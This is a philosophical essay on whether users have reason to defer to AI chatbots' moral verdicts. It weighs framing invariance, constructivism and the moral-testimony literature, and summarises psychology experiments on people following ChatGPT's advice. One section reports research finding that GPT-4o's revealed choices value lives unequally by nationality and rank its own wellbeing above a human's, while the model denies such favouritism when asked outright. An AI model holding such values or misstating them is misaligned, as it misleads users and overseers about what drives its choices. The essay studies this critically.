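Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, thinks Caligula does contradict himself. On her view, anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, and therefore to basic duties towards other people. If she is right, no fully coherent agent could endorse torture for fun, and full coherence would guarantee correct verdicts on at least the basic duties. Street denies that valuing something, in itself, commits anyone to a particular morality. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be rash to trust a model because of Korsgaard's argument.

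How much coherence rules out also depends on how long an agent has to stay coherent. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his own pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, considers what happens if his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets having arranged the agony. His earlier and later selves would then have conflicting preferences, although each might be coherent while it lasted. A chatbot that condemns an act in one conversation and approves of it in the next can likewise be coherent within each conversation but not across them.

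### Correct from whose standpoint

Suppose Lena, who values loyalty to family above nearly everything else, asks a model whether to report her brother for cheating on his taxes. The model's answers put obedience to the law first, and its verdict is that she ought to report him. Assume that Lena's values and the model's are both fully coherent. On Street's view, Lena's own values settle what she has reason to do, so that verdict is wrong. It would be correct only for an agent with the model's values, and the model's coherence therefore gives Lena no reason to adopt it unless she shares those values.

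The point also holds when people reason badly about their own values. Suppose Lena correctly works out what follows from her values in 70 of 100 cases. The model makes no mistakes in reasoning from its own values, but its verdicts match those that follow from hers in only 60 cases. On Street's view, Lena's values set the only standard that applies to her, so deferring to the model would reduce her correct verdicts from 70 to 60. A constructivist looking for an adviser should prefer something like Giubilini and Savulescu's software, which works from principles the user supplies.

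Not all constructivists make the standpoint so personal. Maclure defends a Humean view in which values also develop between people over history. If the relevant standpoint belongs to a community, a model that learned from the community's writing may share much more of it than Caligula would. The model's coherence could then help people work out what they are already committed to. But someone would still have to check that the model had learned those commitments and not others.

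| View | Can a fully coherent agent be wrong? | What full coherence would establish about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Nothing by itself, though it may be a sign of correct verdicts |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | Not about its own reasons | Its verdicts are correct for agents with its values |
| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | Not about basic duties | It respects the duties that bind everyone |

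Street argues that if moral truth is independent of what anyone values, as realists claim, then Caligula and countless other coherent eccentrics, such as someone who lives to count blades of grass, have all missed it. Ordinary people would need extraordinary luck to have found it. If there were a thousand coherent systems of values, each equally likely to be correct, anyone's chance of holding the correct one would be one in a thousand.

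*moral lottery* (2011), another blog post, replies that a realist need not give each system equal odds. People give equal odds to lottery tickets because they know how the draw works, and no such draw assigns moral truths. A realist who finds cruelty plainly wrong can give Caligula's system almost no chance of being true. This is a good reply, but the realist bases those odds on her moral judgment, not on coherence. She would have to look at what a coherent model values before judging how likely it is to be right.

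Constructivists can also say that a framing-invariant model is mistaken, because a model can give the same answer under every wording and still be far from fully coherent. Suppose a model advises Maria, under every framing, to ignore her neighbour's frail father, but also accepts that people should protect the helpless when they can do so with little sacrifice. Its advice conflicts with that principle, so Street could call the advice mistaken by the model's own standards. Realists and Humean constructivists disagree only about a model with no such conflicts, and no one has built one.

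### Coherent rankings of lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that larger language models have more coherent preferences. A "preference" here is a pattern in a model's choices. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then looked for numerical values, or utilities, that would predict the choices.

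The scale fitted larger models better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. This doesn't contradict the failures that Wasson and colleagues found, because a single circle among seven principles was enough to fail their test, and because they analysed the two orders separately.

Some of the values behind these choices were objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If the calculations are right, GPT-4o looks a little like the coherent villains, because it has an orderly set of values that nearly everyone would reject.

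A ratio of ten to one says less than it seems to. For each country, the researchers fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

U is the utility of N lives, b is the utility of a single life, and a measures how strongly the model's choices respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, then N lives in the first are worth one life in the second when a ln N + b₁ = b₂, which gives

N = exp((b₂ − b₁)/a)

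A tenfold ratio therefore requires b₂ − b₁ to be about 2.3 times a. The researchers' formula for turning utilities into choices shows how different the underlying preferences could be. Suppose every utility has a variance of 1 and the model must choose between one life in each country.

| Response to numbers (a) | Gap between the countries (b₂ − b₁) | Chance of choosing the favoured country | Ratio |
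|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 95% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 56% | 10 to 1 |

In the first row the model strongly favours one nationality. In the second it is nearly indifferent between the nationalities, but also between saving one person and saving ten. That would be a serious fault in a moral adviser, but a different one from national favouritism. The ratio is the same in both rows, so we need the fitted values of a to distinguish them.

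The format of the questions creates further doubt. A model that considers two lives equally valuable cannot say so when the only permitted answers are "A" and "B". If it always picks the first option, its pooled answers come to 50%, and the method treats it as indifferent. That may be a sensible reading, even though a model that follows the order of the options is not weighing the outcomes. Some of the coherence may also come from the pooling, as it did in several of the averaged rankings that Wasson and colleagues examined. But larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison, which suggests that pooling doesn't explain all of it. Huang's results are another reason for caution, because forcing models to give one-word answers created much of the unsteadiness he measured.

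Preferring an outcome also differs from judging that it is better. A father may prefer that his own child survive without thinking that her life is worth more than another child's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny favouring one country's people if asked outright. They take the choices to reveal values that the denial hides. But by Rawls's standard, a general principle and a set of particular choices are not in equilibrium if they conflict, even if the choices are consistent with one another. On Street's view too, the ranking would be a mistake by the model's own standards if it couldn't survive scrutiny in light of a principle of equal value that the model also holds. Street and the realist would disagree about the ranking only if a later model resolved the conflict by giving up the principle.

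It is unclear whether a language model has a standpoint of its own. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar cite other researchers' claim that language models are not integrated individuals to explain why a model's grasp of moral concepts doesn't predict how it behaves. If that claim is right, a constructivist has no single standpoint from which to call a model's verdicts correct, and coherent answers to one kind of question would not supply one.

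Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. The training reduced the model's political bias, and its effects carried over to new scenarios. Developers can apparently replace one set of values with another, so a model's coherence is little evidence of which values it will have. If correctness depended on the model's standpoint, developers could change which of its verdicts were correct by retraining it.

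### Assessing a model without agreed answers

Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to stop grading models against supposedly correct moral answers, except in extreme cases. They argue that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions. Yet 52 of the 69 studies they surveyed compared models' verdicts with a reference standard, often the judgments of paid crowd-workers.

Pooling people's judgments doesn't remove the difficulty, because majority views can contradict each other even when each person's views are consistent. In this invented example, three people consider whether a company may read its employees' private messages.

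| | Reading them invades privacy | Invading privacy is always wrong | Reading them is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model trained to match the majority on every question would learn the contradiction.

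Instead, Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether it is reasonable, the standard that citizens of a diverse society apply to one another. They look for verdicts within an acceptable range, adequate reasons for those verdicts, consistency across morally similar cases, and reasonable mistakes. A model with these qualities would help people cooperate. Users could predict how it would respond to different reasons and take precautions against its mistakes.

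Caligula and Hare's fanatic could both pass a test of consistency, so it takes the requirement of an acceptable range to exclude them. That requirement is also among the least studied. Of the 69 papers, 28 assessed consistency and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Somebody also has to set the range. A panel in 1800 would probably have accepted the view that husbands may rule their wives, and it might have excluded the view that they may not. Such an assessment can catch a model whose views are outrageous by current standards, but it will miss errors that most reasonable people share, and it may penalise a model for holding a correct view before most people accept it.

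The assessment also cannot settle a disputed case. A consequentialist model that approves of pushing the man off the footbridge and a model that follows the doctrine of double effect and condemns it could both meet all four requirements. A user would learn that each is a reasonable adviser, but they would give her opposite advice. Their reasons might help her decide if those reasons actually produced the verdicts, but none of the surveyed papers checked whether they did.

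Snoswell and colleagues also want models to be steerable, so that a user or community can adjust a model's moral outlook within reasonable limits. This would let Lena tell the model that family loyalty comes first. But a model that is both steerable and invariant should change its verdict when she states her values and ignore her opinion of the verdict. "I put my family first" and "I don't think I should report him" are easy to confuse, and a developer who trains a model to ignore the second may teach it to ignore the first too.

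## From a steady verdict to a reason to defer

Even if a model gave the same moral verdict under every wording, and its verdicts were consistent and within the range that reasonable people accept, a user would still need a reason to adopt them. The argument for deference supplies one in its fourth premise, that people have reason to defer to a judge who makes fewer mistakes than they do. Optimists about moral deference have defended this idea for human advisers, but pessimists have several objections that would apply even to an adviser who was nearly always right.

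### The case for deferring

Sliwa, in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. Part of her case concerns people who ask for moral advice because they suspect their own judgment is biased. Suppose a woman is settling her aunt's estate, and a neighbour tells her the aunt promised him £5,000. Nothing is in writing, and the money would otherwise go to the woman. She thinks the promise doesn't bind her, but she notices that this conclusion is convenient for her. So she asks a sensible friend who has nothing to gain, and accepts the friend's answer. Few people would criticise her for this, and many would think worse of her if she had trusted her own judgment.

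Someone who knows that wording affects her judgment has a similar reason to consult another judge. But the woman chose her friend because he is sensible as well as disinterested. If he had once tossed a coin to decide that unwritten promises are never binding, and had stuck to the result ever since, his advice would be worthless even though he would be disinterested and steady.

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal. Suppose someone faces 100 decisions affecting other people. On her own judgment she would wrong someone in 30 of them, and by following an adviser she would wrong someone in 20. If she insists on thinking for herself, she will wrong others in ten more decisions. Enoch concludes that deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even morally required.

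The seriousness of the mistakes matters too. If her 30 mistakes were all small discourtesies and the adviser's 20 included approving a killing, following the adviser would put other people in more danger. A flip rate sets a minimum for the number of mistakes a model makes but doesn't measure how serious they are.

Reisner and Van Weelden (2015), in *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, argue for the optimist view with the case of Gillian, who runs aground on an island whose inhabitants attack all visitors. She can escape safely if she shoots the man in front of her with a harpoon gun, but he may mean her no harm, and she has no time to think. She could have brought either a device that displays a moral expert's beliefs on her glasses or a pill that speeds up her thinking enough to reach the conclusions she would have reached with plenty of time. A pessimist presumably has to recommend the pill,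 because it involves no deference. But the expert is more likely to be right, and Reisner and Van Weelden find it puzzling that anyone could advise Gillian to choose the less accurate option when a man's life is at stake.

They define a moral expert as someone whose moral beliefs are each significantly more likely to be true than a non-expert's. If the device in the story displayed the beliefs of someone who was merely steady, Gillian would have no reason to expect them to be better than her own. All three optimist arguments also depend on reliability, and invariance matters only as a sign of it. Removing framing effects reduces mistakes only if the judgments that varied mostly settle on the right answer.

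Writers on AI sometimes move quickly from the steadiness of a system's verdicts to a reason to defer to them. Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator*, an essay that opposes moral deference to AI, says the case for deference rests partly on the hope that an AI system can "apply consistent reasoning without fatigue or emotional distortion". That hope is reasonable, since tired or angry judges make mistakes, but a system free of fatigue and anger can still reason consistently from a bad principle.

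### The credentials problem

An optimist therefore needs to know which judges are reliable. The credentials problem is the difficulty of identifying a moral expert without already knowing the moral truth. Reisner and Van Weelden report Michael Cholbi's argument that nobody can identify moral experts, so the question of deferring to them doesn't really arise. Sarah McGrath has suggested that moral deference may be no worse in principle than deference about other things, but that superior moral judgment is very hard to recognise in practice.

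Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, presents the problem as a dilemma and then tries to resolve it. To establish that an adviser has a good track record, a person has to know which of its past verdicts were right. If she can tell, she seems not to need the adviser, and if she can't, she has no track record to go on.

Howell replies that someone deciding whether to defer might judge well on some questions, use those to test the adviser, and then defer on others. She could also accept other people's word that the adviser is reliable, as the public does with scientists who hold prestigious posts. People also often believe a source without checking it, as when they ask a stranger for directions, and nobody could know anything if every source had to be verified by another.

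These replies work less well for a chatbot. Two models can agree on every easy case, such as torturing people for fun, and still disagree about the footbridge, so a good record on questions the user can judge may not carry over to the ones that trouble her. Vouching for scientists ultimately rests on predictions that come true and machines that work, but nobody who vouches for a model's disputed moral verdicts has a comparable way to check them. A person who follows a stranger's bad directions soon discovers the mistake, but she can follow bad moral advice for years without finding out.

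In *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, McShane (2019) argues that all the major theories of how testimony justifies belief also apply to moral testimony. If she is right, a trustworthy model's word on a moral question could justify a belief just as its word on chemistry could. But her argument doesn't help establish whether the model is trustworthy.

### What a failed test rules out

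The best argument for invariance is that anyone can test for it without knowing the correct verdict. If a model changes its verdict when only the wording changes, a consequentialist and a defender of double effect can agree that it has made a mistake, even if they disagree about which verdict is wrong. Hardly any other test of moral judgment allows this, so testing for invariance can help rule out a model as a moral authority, though passing the test can't establish that it is one.

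How much a failure should count against a model depends on what the user wants from it. Under the formula for framing errors, a judge who flips on a share d of cases must be wrong at least d/2 of the time. A user who is wrong 30% of the time can therefore reject any model that flips on more than 60% of cases, but few models flip that often. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed about 24% of verdicts by changing the point of view, and even if every change was a mistake, that would guarantee an error rate of only 12%. Rejecting every model that flips would be a poor policy, since a judge who flips on one case in ten can still be right 95% of the time.

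A failure is much more damaging to the model's verdict on the case where it occurs. If the model permits an act in one wording and condemns it in the other, a user can get whichever verdict she likes by choosing her words, so neither verdict gives her a reason to believe anything about the act. In *Moral testimony*, Zhuang (2024), an optimist, likewise thinks that deferring is less permissible when the adviser cannot hold a stable judgment, and adds that good reasons should support the judgment. A user tempted to adopt a verdict should therefore ask about the case in both wordings. If the answers conflict, that is enough reason to set the verdict aside. If they agree, she has only the evidence that a pass provides, which is weak when developers have trained the model to pass.

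### Objections to a judge who is usually right

Suppose someone solved the credentials problem and found a model to be both reliable and invariant. Howell imagines such a product, an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as easily as Google Maps gives directions. He thinks there is something wrong with using it, but he concedes to optimists that young children have to defer, that people should defer in extreme emergencies, and that an adult who can't learn a moral fact in any other way without substantial burden should perhaps almost always defer. He claims only that moral deference has a drawback that other deference generally lacks, so it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

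This drawback must involve more than a lack of credentials. Howell describes a man with "moral amnesia", who has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong. The man has no reason to think he was a worse judge then than he is now, but it still seems odd for him to adopt the belief because he once held it. If he had forgotten his wife's name, it would not be odd for him to accept his earlier belief about it.

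Howell also distinguishes several kinds of deference. Taking someone's word that animals suffer, and concluding that eating them is wrong, is deference about facts, which he finds unproblematic. Asking a priest how to balance one's own commitments to honesty and to one's parents is more troubling, especially if one doesn't know how the priest reached his answer. Adopting an entirely new value on the priest's word troubles Howell most. Relying on Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which works from the user's principles, involves the second kind. Accepting a chatbot's reply that just says "yes, that was wrong" could involve any of the three, and the user may not know which.

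### Understanding why an act is wrong

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills accepts moral advice that the hearer critically assesses, but she objects to trusting what she calls pure moral testimony, which comes without reasons, such as the statement "it is wrong to eat animals". As Landes and colleagues explain Hills's view, a person who learns only that she shouldn't steal from a friend doesn't know what makes stealing wrong, so she will struggle with later cases involving theft and can't justify her conduct to others. A model that answers "wrong" to five wordings of the same question gives its user no more understanding of why the act is wrong than a model that answers once.

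Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, is a pessimist but rejects this explanation. People often trust their own moral intuitions without understanding them. Many who would pull the lever but refuse to push the man can't explain the difference, yet few people think it improper for them to rely on their own reaction. So a lack of understanding doesn't explain why relying on someone else's reaction seems worse.

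An optimist can also value understanding and still accept testimony. A blog post, *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), argues that the value of understanding doesn't count against relying on testimony as part of an ongoing inquiry. The woman settling the estate could pay the neighbour on her friend's word and work out later why the promise mattered. This is a good reply for someone who does go on to think about the reasons, but it is weaker for a user who asks a chatbot for verdicts every day and never returns to them.

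### Character and practice

Howell's own objection concerns virtue. Landes and colleagues illustrate it with a person who becomes vegan only because a philosopher friend told her to. Her behaviour looks virtuous but doesn't come from any appreciation of what is wrong with eating animals, and by deferring she has missed a chance to develop that appreciation. The Cosmos Institute essay makes a similar point with Adam Smith's impartial spectator, the imagined observer through whose eyes people judge their own conduct. Smith thought people become better judges by making the effort to imagine this observer, and Cosmos Institute argues that asking a chatbot for the verdict removes that effort.

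Fileva answers that a belief can fall short of the ideal without being improper. A perfectly wise person would both understand the reasons and have the right feelings, but people regularly rely on just one of these and nobody objects. Enoch instead attributes the unease to an expectation that a moral judge will respond emotionally to the cruelty or unfairness of an act, which is hard for someone who has only heard that the act is wrong. He thinks this explains why deference seems suspicious but doesn't show that it is unjustified. Having his £5,000 presumably matters more to the neighbour than helping the woman develop her moral judgment.

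The objection is harder to dismiss if lost practice leads to more mistakes later. Suppose that someone errs in 30% of her decisions, and that following an adviser reduces this to 20%. Suppose also that relying on the adviser weakens her own judgment, so that she errs in 40% of the decisions she has to make without it. If she can consult it in a share u of her decisions, her error rate is

error = 0.2u + 0.4(1 − u)

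This is below 30% only if u is above one half. The figures are invented, but many moral decisions come up during a conversation, when nobody can stop to consult an app. An optimist who cares about the risk to other people should therefore care about the user's skill as well as the adviser's.

### A duty to take part

Fileva thinks these accounts fail because they focus on the individual in isolation. In her view, members of Western societies mostly treat morality as a shared enterprise in which every competent adult has a duty to use her own moral judgment, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. That is why "I believe the war is just because Beth told me that it is" sounds wrong. Physics is different because nobody thinks physicists would get closer to the truth by consulting everyone.

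Fileva's argument is partly about accuracy. Even a very wise person may fail to consider every perspective, and someone who defers to one authority risks following someone selfish or misguided. She also thinks that people can lose their dignity by deferring. She quotes the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment all his life and finds that he "can't even say I made my own mistakes".

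Fileva defends only a presumption against deference. Strong reasons can override it, for example when the stakes are high and deferring gives the best chance of being right. She accepts that many religious and traditional communities have other practices, although she sees dangers in those practices.

The optimists reply that a shared enterprise itself requires some deference. Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that taking part well in joint deliberation can require limited deference to others, and that people who refuse to defer and trust themselves too much can derail it. Zhuang compares moral inquiry to a division of labour. Few people have worked out for themselves why each ordinary rule against lying or stealing holds, and someone who insists on checking everything a thoughtful friend tells her may be disrespecting him.

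Both replies are stronger for people than for chatbots. A friend takes part in the deliberation, has to live with its results, and may feel insulted if nobody believes him. A user who ignores a chatbot's verdict doesn't obviously wrong anyone or exclude a fellow citizen. On Fileva's view, the user could still use the chatbot to find objections she would otherwise have missed, provided she then does her share of the judging.

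### Doubting one's own verdict without adopting another

All these objections concern forming a moral belief because someone else holds it. In *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, Lee, Robson and Sinclair point out that testimony can have another role. Suppose two historians have read the same books about the princes who disappeared in the Tower of London. One concludes that Richard III killed them, and the other says he didn't. The second historian's statement may show the first that she misread the documents she has, though it adds no new ones. The statement is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she is judging the question rather than about the question itself. Similarly, a diner who calculates her share of a bill as £17.88 should lose some confidence if the other nine diners all get £17.99.

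Lee and colleagues explore the view that moral testimony can never justify forming a moral judgment but can sometimes justify suspending one or lowering one's confidence in it. Most pessimists could accept this. A person who suspends her verdict doesn't acquire a new one that she fails to understand, so Hills's objection doesn't apply. Nor does she hand control of her moral thinking to someone else. If a reliable source tells her that a drug was affecting her when she last thought about a moral question, she should doubt her conclusion, and by doubting it she governs her own mind. But if she then adopted the source's verdict on the question, she would be forming a new judgment from testimony, and both objections would apply.

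This gives a steady model a modest role. Suppose a woman reads the "kill" wording of the trolley case and condemns pulling the lever, while the model permits it. If the model's answer changed with the wording, she could attribute their disagreement to the wording it happened to receive. A steady model's disagreement needs another explanation, which may be that the wording swayed her. Lee and colleagues also accept two conditions from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Testimony shouldn't count again if it isn't independent of testimony already considered, so the same answer under five wordings may count only once. It also shouldn't count if there is compelling evidence that the person giving it misjudged the case, and an answer that changes when that case is reworded would often provide such evidence.

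The disagreement is weaker evidence of a framing effect than it may seem. Suppose that framing determines her verdict in 20% of cases, where she is right half the time, and that she is right in 80% of the rest. Suppose that the model is right in 70% of both kinds of case and that its mistakes are independent of hers. They will disagree in 50% of the cases where framing determines her verdict and in 38% of the others. The probability that framing determined her verdict, given that they disagree, is

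(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.38) ≈ 25%

The disagreement raises the probability only from 20% to 25%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the probability would rise to about 35%. She would usually learn more about this by reading the "save" wording herself.

Lee and colleagues' argument requires less of the adviser than Enoch's does. It assumes only a peer, someone whom one has no reason to think better or worse than oneself at moral questions. Cory Davia and Michele Palmira argue in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, whose word is no better than one's own. A user who can show only that a model is about as good as she is may therefore have reason to doubt her own verdict but no reason to replace it with the model's.

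Lee and colleagues tentatively suggest a further condition for moral testimony, that the speaker acts on it. In their example, Sally and Bertie are equally good moral judges, and both say that eating meat is wrong, but Sally avoids meat while Bertie eats steak and invests in factory farms. They think Bertie's word should count for less, perhaps because moral inquiry aims to bring people's actions into line and his never change. They admit that not everyone shares this intuition. If they are right, it would matter whether a model that affirms the equal value of all lives also makes choices that fit that principle. Mazeika and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that it does.

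### Replacing one's judgment or adding to it

Even a user with grounds to think a model is more reliable than she is must decide what to do with her own reasons. Lange (2025) discusses two answers in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Under what he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised authority replaces the user's own reasons. Under the total evidence view, the output is one reason among others, though possibly a weighty one.

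The argument for replacement starts from the authority's track record. If a model is right more often than its user, she can expect to lose accuracy on average when she overrules it. The argument works if she can't tell which cases she is likely to get right, but if she can, she does better by taking her own confidence into account.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, its mistakes are independent of the user's, and it calls an act permissible. The table shows how confident the user should then be that the act is wrong, given her earlier confidence. To get the figures for weighing, I multiply her prior odds that the act is wrong by 0.3/0.7, the chance that the model calls a wrong act permissible divided by the chance that it calls a permissible act permissible.

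| Her confidence before | After weighing | After replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 70% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 63% | 30% |
| 90% | 79% | 30% |

A user who starts out 80% sure the act is wrong still thinks it is probably wrong after weighing the model's answer, but a user who replaces her judgment with the model's reverses her verdict. The calculation assumes her confidence is accurate. If she is right only half the time when she feels 80% sure, she belongs in the first row, where the two methods give the same result. Changing her verdict when the wording changes is one sign that her confidence is too high.

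Lange rejects replacement because its familiar dangers are worse with AI. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered whatever they know, and they often can't see its reasons. Human authorities reveal their limits by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but he thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. Training for invariance makes this worse in one respect, because contradictory answers to different wordings at least warn the user.

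Lange's final rule is closer to replacement than his general description suggests. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has relevant reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. His examples are systems such as medical imaging tools that have been through rigorous clinical trials, and he thinks few current systems qualify. Disputed moral questions probably fall outside any system's validated domain, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to validate a model against. His account therefore supports deferring to AI in some fields, but not on disputed moral questions.

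### Advisers that make people think

Landes and colleagues would avoid the choice by building advisers that users don't defer to. Their "inspiration machine" might ask "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?", while an "authority machine" tells the user what to order. Grammar alone doesn't separate the two, because "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as a command, and a statement can prompt reflection if the user treats it as something to argue with.

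The adviser needs some credibility, though less than an authority does. A scientist will check whether she ran the right statistical tests if a trained statistician asks, but she will laugh and forget the question if it comes from a colleague who makes the same joke every week. Similarly, users won't stop to think because of a chatbot they regard as a joke, and they will see no need to think if they regard it as an oracle. Landes and colleagues see a danger that users will stop thinking even when advisers start from the user's own principles, because a user may feel that her moral work is finished once she has entered them.

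Invariance matters less for this purpose. An adviser that showed the user both wordings and asked why her answer had changed could help her even if its own verdicts were unsteady. But this takes time and effort that Gillian couldn't have spared on the island and that many users won't want to put in at home.

### Two wordings of one lie

Ruth's mother has dementia and lives in a care home. Most evenings she asks when her husband is coming, although he died four years ago. A nurse asks Ruth whether it is all right to spare her mother pain by saying that he will be late, and Ruth says yes. A week later a cousin asks whether it is all right to lie to Ruth's mother about his death, and Ruth says no. Both questions concern the same reply, and Ruth knew all the facts each time. She gives a chatbot both wordings and three others, and it answers every time that the reply is permissible.

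On Enoch's view, Ruth should follow the chatbot if doing so lowers her risk of wronging her mother. Her own judgment here is no better than a coin toss, so even a chatbot that is right in only 60% of such cases would lower her risk from 50% to 40%. But its five matching answers don't show that it is that accurate, and neither would a good average record on easier questions. Sliwa's argument would equally support asking the nurse, who has watched many families face this choice and is less upset by it than Ruth is.

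Hills would have Ruth ask for the chatbot's reasons and judge them for herself. It might tell her that her mother forgets the news overnight and grieves again each time she hears it. If Ruth checks that this is true and sees why it matters, she no longer depends on the chatbot's word. Howell could accept Ruth relying on the chatbot for facts about how memory fails in dementia, but he would be more troubled if she let it decide how to balance her own commitments to honesty and kindness. If she has to answer her mother within seconds, he could agree that she should follow its advice but still think it would be better if she had seen the answer herself.

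Fileva would expect Ruth to try to work it out first, and to discuss it with her brother, who will have to answer the same question. Telling him that the chatbot said it was fine wouldn't explain much. Zhuang allows people to accept a verdict that they could reasonably expect to reach themselves after more thought. That doesn't help Ruth yet, because she has reached both verdicts and doesn't know which one she would settle on.

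On Lee and colleagues' view, Ruth should suspend judgment, and she had reason to do so before she opened the chatbot. Her two conflicting answers show that her judgment went wrong. The chatbot agrees with one and disagrees with the other, so it adds little, and she shouldn't adopt its verdict as her own. This leaves her without an answer for her mother tonight. Howell distinguishes deferring in belief from deferring in action, so Ruth could say that her father will be late without deciding whether saying so is right. But he suspects that deferring in action is also a problem in moral matters, even if it is harmless when choosing a shirt.

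As long as Ruth has no view of her own, she reaches the same conclusion whether she weighs the chatbot's answer or replaces her judgment with it, because the answer is all she has to go on. The results differ if she remembers her mother saying, before her illness, that she always wanted the truth, however painful. Suppose this makes Ruth 80% confident that the lie is wrong. If she treats the chatbot as right 70% of the time, weighing its answer leaves her 63% confident, while replacing her judgment leaves her 30% confident. Under Lange's rule, she should reconsider, because the chatbot's answer did not take the remark into account. She can mention the remark and ask again. If the verdict changes, that is not a framing effect, because what her mother wanted is relevant to how Ruth should treat her.

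Landes and colleagues would prefer a chatbot that asked Ruth what she had been thinking about each time. She might realise that the nurse's question made her picture her mother crying, and that her cousin's made her think of the trust between them. With both in mind, she might notice a reply that neither wording suggested, such as asking her mother to tell her about him.

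## How people use AI moral advice, and what happens when they share its errors

Philosophers argue about when a person like Ruth has reason to adopt a chatbot's verdict, and psychologists have studied when people actually do. Their experiments suggest that people follow moral advice with little regard for the adviser's record, and usually without being able to tell whether the advice would change if the question were framed differently. A mistake in one popular model can therefore reach everyone who follows its advice.

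### Advice that contradicted itself

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then gave each participant either the lever case or the footbridge case, along with one of six such answers. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a "moral advisor".

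The advice influenced people's verdicts in both cases. In the footbridge case, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. At least 38% of these participants would therefore have given a different verdict had they seen the other answer. That is nearly twice the average gap Demaree-Cotton found for changes of order and similar framings. Yet 80% of all participants said they would have judged the same way without advice.

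The effect may be smaller among ordinary users. Krügel and colleagues included only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who paid less attention to the advice presumably followed it less.

Krügel and colleagues call consistency "an uncontroversial ethical requirement" and suggest that consistent advice could improve users' moral judgment. Their figures support this only if the advice is also correct. Suppose that pushing the man is wrong. If ChatGPT always advised against it, 25% of users would wrongly approve of pushing him. If it always advised in favour, 63% would, compared with about 44% if half the users got each answer.

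### Following advice without its reasons

Participants may have followed ChatGPT's advice because they found its arguments convincing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by deleting the arguments from some of the answers. Among 1,269 people who judged the footbridge case, the advice had at least as much influence without an argument as with one. With an argument, 70% approved of pushing the man after advice in favour and 27% after advice against. Without one, the figures were 77% and 23%. People rated the advice as more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it.

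In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday dilemmas instead. In one, a man promises to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. They looked for two signs of deference. If people defer to a source they trust, a better adviser should persuade them more. If the recommendation itself persuades them, removing the reasons for it should make little difference.

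In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six dilemmas with advice written by GPT-4o. Half believed the advice came from ChatGPT and half believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. They answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference to the answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

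The second study, with 490 people, measured answers before and after the advice. Participants first asked an AI system for help with other problems. Landes and colleagues had instructed it to give some people useful advice and others useless advice, such as holding daily "interpretive dance sessions" to deal with lazy teammates. The system then advised everyone on the laptop dilemma or a similar one about a used car. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the advice, calculated from the coefficients of the study's statistical model.

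| Earlier advice from the same system | Altruistic advice | Selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 6 points | 18 points |
| Useless | 11 points | 18 points |

People who had seen the system's bad record rated it as much less trustworthy, but the record did not reduce the system's influence. Landes and colleagues report an average change of 18.5 points across all conditions, but that figure appears to count movement in either direction, so it overstates how far people followed the advice. They chose these two dilemmas because advice had shifted people's answers to them in the first study.

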